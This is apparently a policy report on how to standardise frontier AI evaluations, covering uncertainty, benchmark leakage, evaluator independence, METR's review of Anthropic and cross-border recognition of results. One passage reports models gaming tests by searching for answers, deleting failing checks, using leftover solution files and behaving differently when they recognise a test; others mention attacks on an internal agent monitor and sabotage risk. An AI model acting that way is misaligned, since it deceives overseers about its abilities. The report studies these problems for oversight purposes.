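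Extra attempts at the same tasks are a poor substitute for extra tasks. They average out the randomness in the model's answers, but they can't measure how it would do on tasks outside the set. In the third exercise, the uncertainty from repeated runs fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Small tests also make it hard to reserve tasks for the final score. If an evaluator has 50 tasks and follows the Network's rule of thumb, only 10 to 15 remain for that score, and the margin of error grows to between 25 and 30 points. The Network acknowledges that the absolute number of tasks matters more than the percentages. A standard that requires tuning must therefore also require enough tasks for both tuning and final scoring.

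How a standard treats the margin of error affects how large a test developers will want to run. Suppose a standard requires action only when the whole margin around a model's success rate is above 50%. A model would have to score at least 64% on a 50-task test to trigger action, but only 55% on a 500-task test, so a developer that wants to avoid triggering it would choose the small test. If the standard instead clears a model only when the whole margin is below 50%, the model has to score 36% or less on 50 tasks, but 45% is low enough on 500. The same developer would then prefer the large test, which is also more informative for everyone else.

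Many evaluators don't report a margin of error. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. NIST used data from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to illustrate statistical models that can often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

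### What the International Network has agreed

In February 2026 the Network's members published a list of agreed advice, summarised by UK AISI, that includes some of these lessons. Besides stating their objective and uncertainty, evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and decide whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance. They should also check transcripts for problems, describe each evaluation separately, write conclusions that non-specialists can understand, and consider different languages and cultures.

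The members also listed questions they had not settled:

- whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm;
- what evaluators should do first when time and money are short;
- which details are too dangerous to share;
- how flexible a template for reports should be;
- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, and not only the model.

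The first of these is especially important for a safety standard. A maths score can be reproducible and still be irrelevant to any threshold, so drafters have to choose tests by the harm they help predict. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) called the consensus "preliminary". The agency added that its centre for AI testing would continue to advocate for US interests in the discussions.

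The July 2026 guide was the Network's first full best-practice document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the Network wrote it for third-party evaluators and completed it around a meeting in Seoul. At the same time, individual members published their own answers to some of the open questions. France's institute, for example, advised evaluators with few resources to first ask which decision the test will inform and which results would change it, then run quick tests and go deeper only where those find a signal.

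Much of the guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document from the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it as a first public draft in January 2026 and asked for comments by the end of March. The draft sets out voluntary practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guide still links to that draft, so the most detailed international advice on testing depends partly on a text published for comment.

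#### What the guide leaves out

The guide covers automated tests, mostly of capability, in which software or an AI judge grades the answers. The Network chose these because new evaluators are likely to start with them. The guide expressly excludes several other types of test and the interpretation of results. The table shows how much developers' safety commitments depend on what the guide excludes.

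| Outside the guide's scope | A commitment that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Safeguard tests and red-teaming | Promises to release a dangerous model only if its filters keep determined users from getting help |
| Agent tests | Thresholds for automated AI research and for cyberattacks that a model carries out alone |
| Propensity tests | Commitments about sabotage and loss of control |
| Human uplift studies | OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices |
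| Expert capability assessments | Anthropic's threshold for replacing world-leading specialists in a weapons project |
| Interpretation of results | Every if-then promise, because someone has to decide whether a result triggers the "then" |

A developer could follow the guide perfectly and still not know whether its model had crossed most of these thresholds. The guide covers the quick question sets that developers use as a first screen, and frontier models now pass many of those.

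For the excluded subjects, the Network refers readers to other publications on agents and uplift studies. It also notes that many of its practices apply to agents, which its members plan to work on next. On 24 November 2026, the US centre published a first draft on measuring how much AI helps people to do things they otherwise couldn't. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft until 22 February. "SI" is short for "super intelligence". If the final version is exact enough, it could remove much of the room for disagreement that the two novice studies left.

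### The case against fixing methods early

Some researchers who want standards also worry about setting them too soon. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigid standards could hold back the science of evaluation and even do harm, because methods, models and risks keep changing. It proposes a permanent group of independent researchers within the EU's institutions to keep the standards up to date. The token limit in the third exercise illustrates the concern, because the institutes had good evidence that 2.5 million tokens were enough, but only for two models on two sets of puzzles.

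Tests also become less useful over time. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning they no longer distinguished well between the best models. The rate was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old, so even a new test may be of little use by the time several governments have approved it.

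Published tests can leak into training data, so that a model reproduces an answer instead of solving the task. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of 100 tasks without having seen the answers, but the answers to 20 of them have leaked and it gets all of those right. Its expected score is 20 plus 40% of the other 80, or 52%, which takes it over a threshold of 50%.

In a test of dangerous capabilities, a leak like this causes a false alarm, which is disruptive but not dangerous. The error is worse in a safeguard test. If a developer's filters have learned to block the published prompts, the model will look safe even if a slightly reworded request gets through. A developer whose model is near a capability threshold could also lower the model's score by removing the test's exact topics from its training data. The model could then do badly on the test while keeping similar abilities it didn't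 cover.

Models can spoil a test without any help from the developer. Some have searched for the answers online, deleted the checks they were failing or found solution files that the testers had left behind. Because models can recognise tests and behave differently in them, the Network advises evaluators to report whenever a model says it suspects it is being tested. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, and there is no settled way yet to measure how often this happens. A test that stays the same for years and that people discuss online will probably become easier to recognise.

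These are strong arguments against freezing a list of questions, but they don't apply equally to every setting. Publishing a formula for the margin of error, or a rule that ten attempts count, doesn't give a model any answers to memorise. The disagreement over GSM8K came from details that the institutes could have fixed in advance without slowing anyone's research. A standard can therefore be strict about how to count and grade while allowing the tasks to change.

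### Standardising without freezing the tests

Testers can keep the questions private, as NIST does in its AI Technology Evaluation, a programme launched in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. It will start with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, so it does not yet cover the main dangerous capabilities.

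The drawback is that outsiders can't check whether private questions are fair or relevant. Taylor (2026), who set up the US testing centre at NIST, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that safety benchmarks should be public and interpretable. A testing body could reconcile this with the need for private questions by publishing the definition of the ability, the marking scheme and some sample questions, and releasing the live questions once it has replaced them. Outsiders could then check past verdicts, though only after a delay.

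Evaluators can keep a test's questions secret to protect it from leaks, but if they also keep the method secret, others can't compare results. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose even the metrics of its voluntary framework. Other evaluators therefore can't tell whether they are measuring the same thing.

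Expiry dates would deal with saturation and the gradual leaking of questions. The figures on saturation suggest that age alone is a poor guide, so an expiry date should supplement the rule that retires a question set once most frontier models pass it. Private questions should also expire after a certain number of uses, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to see them. When a new test replaces an old one, evaluators should run both on several models for a while. If models that scored 50% on the old test score about 35% on the new one, a threshold of 50% should move to 35%, because keeping it at 50% on a harder test would relax the rule.

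A more cautious option is to standardise what evaluators report and let them choose the method. This suits a young science and would help readers judge whether a result is valid. Keller, Steed and Bergman of the US centre observe in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that reports of model performance often lack the details needed to do so. NIST has also drafted a flexible framework for choosing tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). An organisation using it builds a customised assessment in four stages around its own goals. That could work well for a hospital choosing software, but two AI developers could use it to build assessments that can't be compared.

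Full reporting would have explained why one laboratory got 10% and another 65%, but it would not have settled which score counts. An explanation may be enough for research, but a binding threshold also requires settling which score counts, so the standard has to fix every setting that could change whether a model crosses the threshold. A first edition could divide the settings as follows.

| Setting | Fix in the standard | Leave open, but require in the report |
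|---|---|---|
| Construct | The ability, and what counts as success | Known differences between the test and the real task |
| Model version | Whether safeguards are on or off | Exact version, host and settings |
| Prompts and tools | A baseline setup, and a minimum effort to improve on it | The best setup found, and what else the evaluator tried |
| Attempts | The number that counts towards the threshold | The result of every attempt at every task |
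| Computing budget | The procedure for choosing a limit | The limit, and how often the model reached it |
| Grader | The marking scheme, and a minimum rate of agreement with human reviewers | The actual rate for each language and type of task |
| Sample size and uncertainty | A minimum number of tasks, and which end of the margin counts | The margin, and how the evaluator calculated it |

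## Deciding who tests, what they may see and what they publish

To believe a test result, readers need to know that the method was good, that the tester could report bad news without harming its own interests, and that the tester saw enough of the model or the company to answer the question. A standard therefore needs rules for testers as well as for test methods.

### Who could run the tests

The table compares five kinds of tester. Evaluators funded by donations have their own row because METR is neither a paid contractor nor an accredited body.

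| Tester | Independence | Skill | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lowest, since a bad result can delay its own product | High on its own models, often lower on weapons or disease | Complete | Lowest, and the developer pays |
| Private evaluator that the developer pays | Weak if the developer can hire someone else next time | Varies, but can be specialised | Whatever the contract allows | The developer pays a fee |
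| Evaluator funded by donations | No fee to lose, but it needs the developer's permission | High, with few staff | By agreement | Donors pay |
| Government institute | Free of the developer's money, but open to political pressure | High in some countries, and may include classified knowledge | By agreement, unless a law compels it | Taxpayers pay |
| Accredited body that someone else assigns | Potentially the highest | The accreditor has to check it | Needs a right in law or contract | A levy or shared fund could pay |

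An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on developers. METR runs on donations, but it accepts access and free use of models from the companies it assesses, and it can't do a deep assessment unless a company gives it access.

Government institutes have the same problem where testing is voluntary. In September, Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AISI. In December, the UK government told MPs that the institute had a strong relationship with Anthropic and was still testing the most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA: Anthropic*, 2026). Both can be true, because a company can stay on good terms with a tester and still withhold one model.

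A developer that picks its own evaluators can also choose which of their results to publish. Suppose each of three honest evaluators has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. If the developer hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report, it has a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of being able to publish a false clearance. A standard could prevent this by requiring developers to register every outside evaluation before it starts.

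The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. The paper objects that safety claims rest on tests by the companies themselves or by "company-selected vendors". This description overlooks government testing, but it is fair for most private evaluation.

Accreditation would also make it easier to police the EU Code's exception for developers that found no qualified evaluator, because a regulator could check a developer's claim against a public list of accredited evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an EU AI Office workshop about the qualifications and independence that evaluators need.

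### What each level of access can support

An evaluator with an ordinary public account can get past a model's filters and so show that they fail. But the evaluator needs a version without filters, like those Hong and colleagues used, to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

Some safety claims concern models that the public never sees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. For the report, the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. In a separate exercise, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR reported in October 2026 that they had found several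 new vulnerabilities.

Other claims are arguments in a company's own risk report, so the evaluator has to see the confidential version. Before METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts of the case that two Anthropic models posed a very low risk of sabotage. A year later, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's.

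| Access | Claim it can support | What the evaluator still can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Public use of the finished model | A user can get past these filters | That the model lacks a dangerous ability |
| The model without filters, before release | The model can do these tasks, or fails them after serious elicitation | How the developer uses stronger models internally |
| Internal models and their raw reasoning | The company's agents do or don't show signs of misalignment in these tests | Whether staff act on warning signs |
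| The unredacted risk report and its evidence | The developer's conclusion follows from what it shared | That the developer shared everything relevant |
| Internal data and interviews with staff | AI is speeding up the developer's research by roughly this much | That the developer's own measurements are right |
| Access like an employee's, over months | The developer follows its procedures from day to day | What happens in areas that stay closed |

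An evaluator with the access in a lower row doesn't automatically have the access in the rows above it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic relied on records and interviews, and that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR therefore had to take their benchmark scores from Anthropic. A standard should list the access each claim requires, not just ask for "deep" access.

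Access also doesn't help an evaluator that lacks the expertise to use it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, made this point about the METR team and argued that repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. An assessment this deep therefore need not take much labour, although few people have the skills to do it. METR held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

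Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it saw. The list includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. As Bot Mutiny explains, the main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's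 earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

One part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research is that AI has doubled the company's pace of progress, and these figures don't settle whether it has. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplies it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the pace has tripled and AI's share of the increase is the same, the multiplier is 3/1.4, or about 2.1. METR's plausible range therefore includes values above and below the threshold.

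Outsiders need the rest of the evidence to narrow that range, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

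Anthropic's August risk report shows how much readers can miss when a company publishes only part of what it knows. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had given its research a significant but less than twofold boost. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but a reader could easily have thought that the company was much further from its threshold.

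The redactions led to a dispute with the UK Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the full report. On 4 December White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland office, refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, on the grounds that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing the material, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee that has to judge the risks.

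### Rules for redaction

Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals is serious, because companies may take more risks in a close race, as they do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But almost any informative fact about the speed of AI research could help a rival, so this reason puts hardly any limit on what a company may remove. Anthropic also decided how much the public could read of an assessment of Anthropic itself.

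A standard could set these limits:

- The developer may redact only on listed grounds, such as helping an attacker or revealing a training method, and must label each redaction with its ground.
- It may not redact the evaluator's conclusion, the range of uncertainty around it, or a judgement on whether the model has crossed a threshold.
- The evaluator describes the kind of evidence behind each important redaction, and whether that evidence made the risk look higher or lower.
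- A reader independent of both organisations sees the full version and can order the developer to restore a passage.
- Each redaction expires after a fixed period unless the developer can justify it again.

METR's table already does much of what the third rule requires. That rule can't always work, because METR found some redactions hard to describe without giving away what it had agreed to withhold. The independent reader matters most in those cases. Evaluators don't necessarily check a company's redactions unless someone asks them to. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February risk report, notes that METR did not review whether the company was right to leave out non-public evidence.

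*What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's innovation department (ISED) wrote for a series by members of the International Network, offers a way to decide who gets the full version. It distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight organisations, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. The developer may need every detail, including the weaknesses that testers found. Byrne's committee could plausibly count as a trusted body, but ISED leaves that judgement open, so a standard should name the recipients in advance.

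### A right to disagree in public

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once, which is better evidence of an evaluator's independence than a written policy is. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and framing. In November, METR disagreed again, over whether the July models had crossed the early warning threshold.

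These reviews were possible because Anthropic agreed to them, and another developer could negotiate stricter terms. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of the six METR employees in its offices, but EconoTimes notes that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. An evaluator might therefore be able to publish that it disagrees but not explain why.

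A developer can also put pressure on an evaluator without changing the report, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. A standard could reduce this pressure by fixing the publication date before the work begins. The developer would have a few weeks to correct errors and could attach a reply, but could not delay publication. If the developer later replaced the evaluator, it would have to give its reasons to the accrediting body, which would choose the successor.

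Evaluators may also disagree among themselves. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. METR's official view of the July models was only that a crossing was plausible. A report with a single agreed conclusion can hide such differences, so a standard should let individual evaluators add a dissent.

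### Existing rules for reports and evaluators

ISED recommends that evaluators be as open as they safely can. Its minimum list of what to report largely matches the International Network's advice to state a test's purpose, method, settings and uncertainty, but adds any conflict of interest. ISED says evaluators should withhold dangerous datasets, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that could leak into training data. If they can't share a dataset, they can still explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps include invented examples. ISED supports report templates, including one from the US centre, but warns that overly rigid ones could encourage gaming.

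STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, is narrower and easier to check. It sets out what developers should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks in the reports they publish with their models, and comes with a short template. The signatories of the Paris Call, who promised to publish results in a standard format, could start from a template like this one. Neither STREAM nor the Canadian guidance specifies a test result that should stop a release.

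The AI Evaluator Forum has written rules for evaluators' conduct. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, explains in *Governance* that it founded and chairs the Forum, which published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. AEF-1 is a checklist of minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. In September 2026 the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* added conditions for evaluators who work inside companies. These evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access. No frontier developer should own or govern their organisation, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. The Forum also wants companies to bring in several organisations and let them publish how their conclusions differ.

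More than 200 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations have signed the September letter, but their support doesn't bind developers. Like the Forum, Anthropic says it wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. But it has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators, alongside METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Whether Accenture meets the Forum's condition depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic.

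Some critics think the Forum's rules are too weak. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's twelve members share staff and donors with each other and with the AI industry. For example, one member's chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), finds gaps in AEF-1 itself. AEF-1's employment check misses people who recently left the company, used to consult for it or have a job offer from it. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid control by one, and it lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed.

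These gaps show how bias could enter an evaluation, but they don't show that it has. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence against the strongest charge, that the industry has already captured its evaluators. A standard could still close the gaps with little burden by requiring donors to disclose their stakes and forbidding evaluators to discuss jobs with a company they are assessing. A long ban on hiring developers' former employees would be more burdensome, because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them while working for a developer.

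Proposals for auditing cover the company as well as the model. In early 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of assurance levels for audits of frontier developers, from audits of limited length to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could then tell a brief document review from months of checking, even if both were called "independent audits". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. For instance, a company that passed a narrow audit could use it to deflect questions about risks the auditor never examined.

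### Who should write the standard

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that companies gain power when officials treat evaluations as if they were standards. It uses NIST's definition of a standard as a technical procedure that experts have agreed on, often through a recognised body. An evaluation that a company designs may be technical but lack that agreement. If officials treat it as a standard, the company that sells a model can also help decide what counts as safe, and can use the same test as marketing, a safety measure and an argument against regulation.

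Their concern is partly about expertise. When GPT-4 passed a bar exam, headlines suggested it could do legal work, although practising law is very different from passing the exam. Abdu and Jacobs think such tests shift authority from people who know a field, such as consumer protection or civil rights, to people who know AI. They don't reject evaluations, and they acknowledge that evaluations and standards have long been closely linked in other technical fields.

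Their argument applies most clearly to thresholds. Biologists and statisticians can estimate whether a model doubles a novice's chance of making a weapon, but whether the public should accept that increase is a political question. A developer that writes both the test and the pass mark decides that question for the public.

The usual reply is that developers know things outsiders don't. Anthropic acknowledges this when it says it aims to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. METR's assessment also supports the reply. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump, but that the scores of internal models rule this out. Drafters without such data could set a threshold for research speed that the leading companies had already passed. But METR reached its conclusion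 as an outsider with access to the data, so the reply is a better argument for making developers share evidence with the drafters than for letting developers do the drafting.

Formal standards bodies have the most established procedures for reaching agreement, but they are slow. The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to produce a standard, which is longer than some of the tests in it would stay useful. Large companies can also afford to send more people to committee meetings than charities or small evaluators, so a process open to everyone may still favour developers.

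Governments have been somewhat faster. The International Network formed in 2024 and finished its first guide, which covers only automated tests, in July 2026. The UK AISI will publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to the UK Parliament. Governments don't depend on a developer's sales as its staff do, but they have their own interests. Abdu and Jacobs cite the US government's 2025 plan to use international standards bodies to promote American values and counter authoritarian influence.

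Industry and professional groups can move fastest. The AI Evaluator Forum published its conditions for embedded evaluators in the same month that leading companies called for such evaluators. But a group that writes rules for its own members has reason to choose rules they already meet. The chemical industry's code, for example, required procedures but set no targets.

A drafter could split the job among these groups. Evaluators, developers and government institutes could maintain the technical methods together and update them every few months. A public authority could set the pass marks, the grounds for redaction and the rules on conflicts of interest, after hearing from biologists, security specialists and others who understand the harms. Developers would have to supply evidence for those decisions but would have no vote on them. The authority should publish who proposed each pass mark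 and what evidence they gave, so that outsiders can see how much influence a developer had.

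## Getting results accepted across borders and checking compliance

Even if one country's authority sets sensible pass marks and an independent evaluator applies them, regulators elsewhere may want to repeat the tests. In a mutual recognition agreement, one jurisdiction accepts test results produced under another's supervision. Governments have used these agreements for decades for chemicals and secure IT products.

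### Chemical safety data

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide has to give regulators studies of its toxicity. The OECD text *Mutual Acceptance of Data* explains that a 1981 decision obliges the organisation's members, mostly wealthy countries, to accept safety data from studies done in any other member country if the laboratory followed two sets of rules. The Test Guidelines describe how to carry out each type of study, and the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how a laboratory plans, records and reports its work. A 1989 decision set out how governments check that laboratories comply and how they recognise each other's checks.

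Under the 1981 decision, as quoted in slides from Concawe, a research body of the European oil industry, such data "shall be accepted in other Member countries for purposes of assessment". Governments must therefore accept the data, but not another government's conclusion from it. One country can ban a pesticide while another allows it on the basis of the same study. This arrangement would suit AI, because countries could share test results without first agreeing how much risk is too much.

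According to the OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety*, the system covers 38 OECD members and seven other countries, and the OECD's whole chemicals programme saves an estimated €309 million a year. Nearly all of that saving, which was estimated from 2016 to 2018 data, comes from tests that companies did not have to repeat. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* bases the pesticide portion on 11 new products a year, each needing €21.5 million of tests and sold in an average of 3.5 regions. It assumes that without the system, each region after the first would reject 35% of the data. The saving on pesticides is therefore 11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35, or about €207 million, which is two thirds of the total.

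The 35% comes from surveys of industry, and the estimated saving depends heavily on it. If regulators would have rejected only 20% of the data, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €118 million. The OECD considers its figure conservative because countries would be unlikely to accept so many studies done by different methods. Running the programme costs about €8 million a year, so the savings would exceed the cost even on much less favourable assumptions.

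The system has weaknesses too. Agreeing on new guidelines can take years. Inspectors visit laboratories only occasionally and rely largely on records, so they can miss falsified data. Compliance with Good Laboratory Practice shows that a laboratory followed its procedures, but the laboratory may still have asked the wrong question. Scientists who study bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics, have complained that regulators relied on a few studies that met the rules and gave too little weight to many academic studies that did not.

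### Certificates for IT security

The Common Criteria are an international method for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The manufacturer states which threats its product should resist, a licensed laboratory checks the claims, and a national body issues a certificate. About thirty countries recognise these certificates, but only some of them issue any.

Since 2014, members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement have normally recognised each other's IT security certificates only up to the second of seven assurance levels. They recognise certificates up to the fourth level if the laboratory used a profile that members had developed together for that type of product. Countries can still demand more for their own sensitive systems.

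A certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration, so an update can leave customers using a version that no laboratory has evaluated. Evaluations are also slow and expensive, and manufacturers usually pay the laboratory. In 2017 researchers found that certified Infineon chips had been generating weak encryption keys. The evaluation had missed the flaw, so everyone who relied on it had accepted insecure chips, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on hundreds of thousands of identity cards.

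Any agreement on AI would carry this risk. Suppose an institute has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If five countries all rely on that institute, there is a 20% chance that all five miss it. If two institutes test the model and their errors are independent, the chance falls to 4%. The real drop would be smaller, because institutes that use the same methods tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier cost example, five regulators' separate evaluations cost $51 million and one shared evaluation cost $11 million. Two evaluations in different countries would cost $21 million, which keeps $30 million of the $40 million saving.

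### What AI testing lacks

| Condition | Chemicals | IT security | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | About 150 test guidelines | A common method, with profiles for some types of product | A guide to automated tests, and drafts on other subjects |
| Rules for testers | Good Laboratory Practice | Licensing of laboratories | Voluntary checklists |
| Checks on testers | National inspectors | National certification bodies | No shared system |
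| Duty to accept results | Yes, for data | Yes, up to a limit | **None** |
| A stable object to test | Yes | One version of a product | Models, filters and permissions change often |
| A reason to take the test | Regulators require it before sale | Some government buyers require it | The law requires it in some places only |

The last row may matter most, because mutual recognition spares a company from repeating a test that it has to take anyway. Where testing is voluntary, as in the United States and the United Kingdom, a developer can decline a second test, so recognition offers little reward. Countries would gain more from recognition if they first made some testing compulsory.

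AI regulators have a problem that chemical regulators don't, because the product they test can change. A chemical has the same toxicity in Canada as in Japan, but a developer may switch on different filters in the two countries. Regulators could more easily share a capability result for an exact version of a model without safeguards than a result for the finished product. Like the Common Criteria, a first agreement could be deliberately narrow. It could cover the data from automated capability tests and leave out safeguard tests, classified work and the final decision about release.

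### Routes to recognition

#### Clauses in existing laws

A legislature can allow compliance with another jurisdiction's rule to count as compliance with its own. California's SB 53 has such a clause for incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and if it breaks that rule, it also breaks California's law. Because the clause covers only incident reports and federal rules, California could not use it to accept a test supervised by the UK AISI. Legislators could use the same mechanism to accept test results from named institutes.

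The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Bodies outside the EU can assess high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, if their country has an agreement with the EU, but this provision does not cover general-purpose models.

#### Formal standards bodies

Under the AI Act, a developer that meets a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, so a technical standard can gain legal weight without a new law. World Trade Organization rules also encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

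These bodies work too slowly to maintain test questions. They would be better suited to the parts that change least, such as definitions, record-keeping and rules for laboratories, which would be the AI equivalent of Good Laboratory Practice.

#### The International Network

The government institutes in the International Network already test models together, but the network is not a standard-setting body, as Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) point out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They suggest that it build a technical consensus that formal bodies could use. They would not have it decide what level of risk is acceptable, because that is a question of values more than evidence. The OECD system divides the work in much the same way.

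Sharing results may be harder than agreeing on methods. Adan and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know it will pass the results on. Some results also concern national security, and governments may share those only with countries they already trust with intelligence. Drafters could address the first problem by listing the recipients in the access agreement before testing starts. Because of the second, some countries would probably see a full report and others only its conclusion.

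#### The Call for Control

Twenty countries and the European Commission supported a more ambitious route in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on 21 September. The signatories want companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

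That institution would do three jobs. Setting standards requires technical staff and a procedure for agreeing on them. Verification requires access to models and perhaps to data centres, which governments or companies would have to grant. Convening states requires little more than an agreed threshold and someone with the authority to call the meeting, so it could begin first. But the signatories have promised only to explore the idea and have not specified any thresholds.

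*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day later. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and credible ways to evaluate powerful systems (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

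### Working without the United States and China

An institution that neither country joined would struggle to verify anything about most frontier models before release. In September President Trump told the UN that the United States would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as the Global Times reported in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

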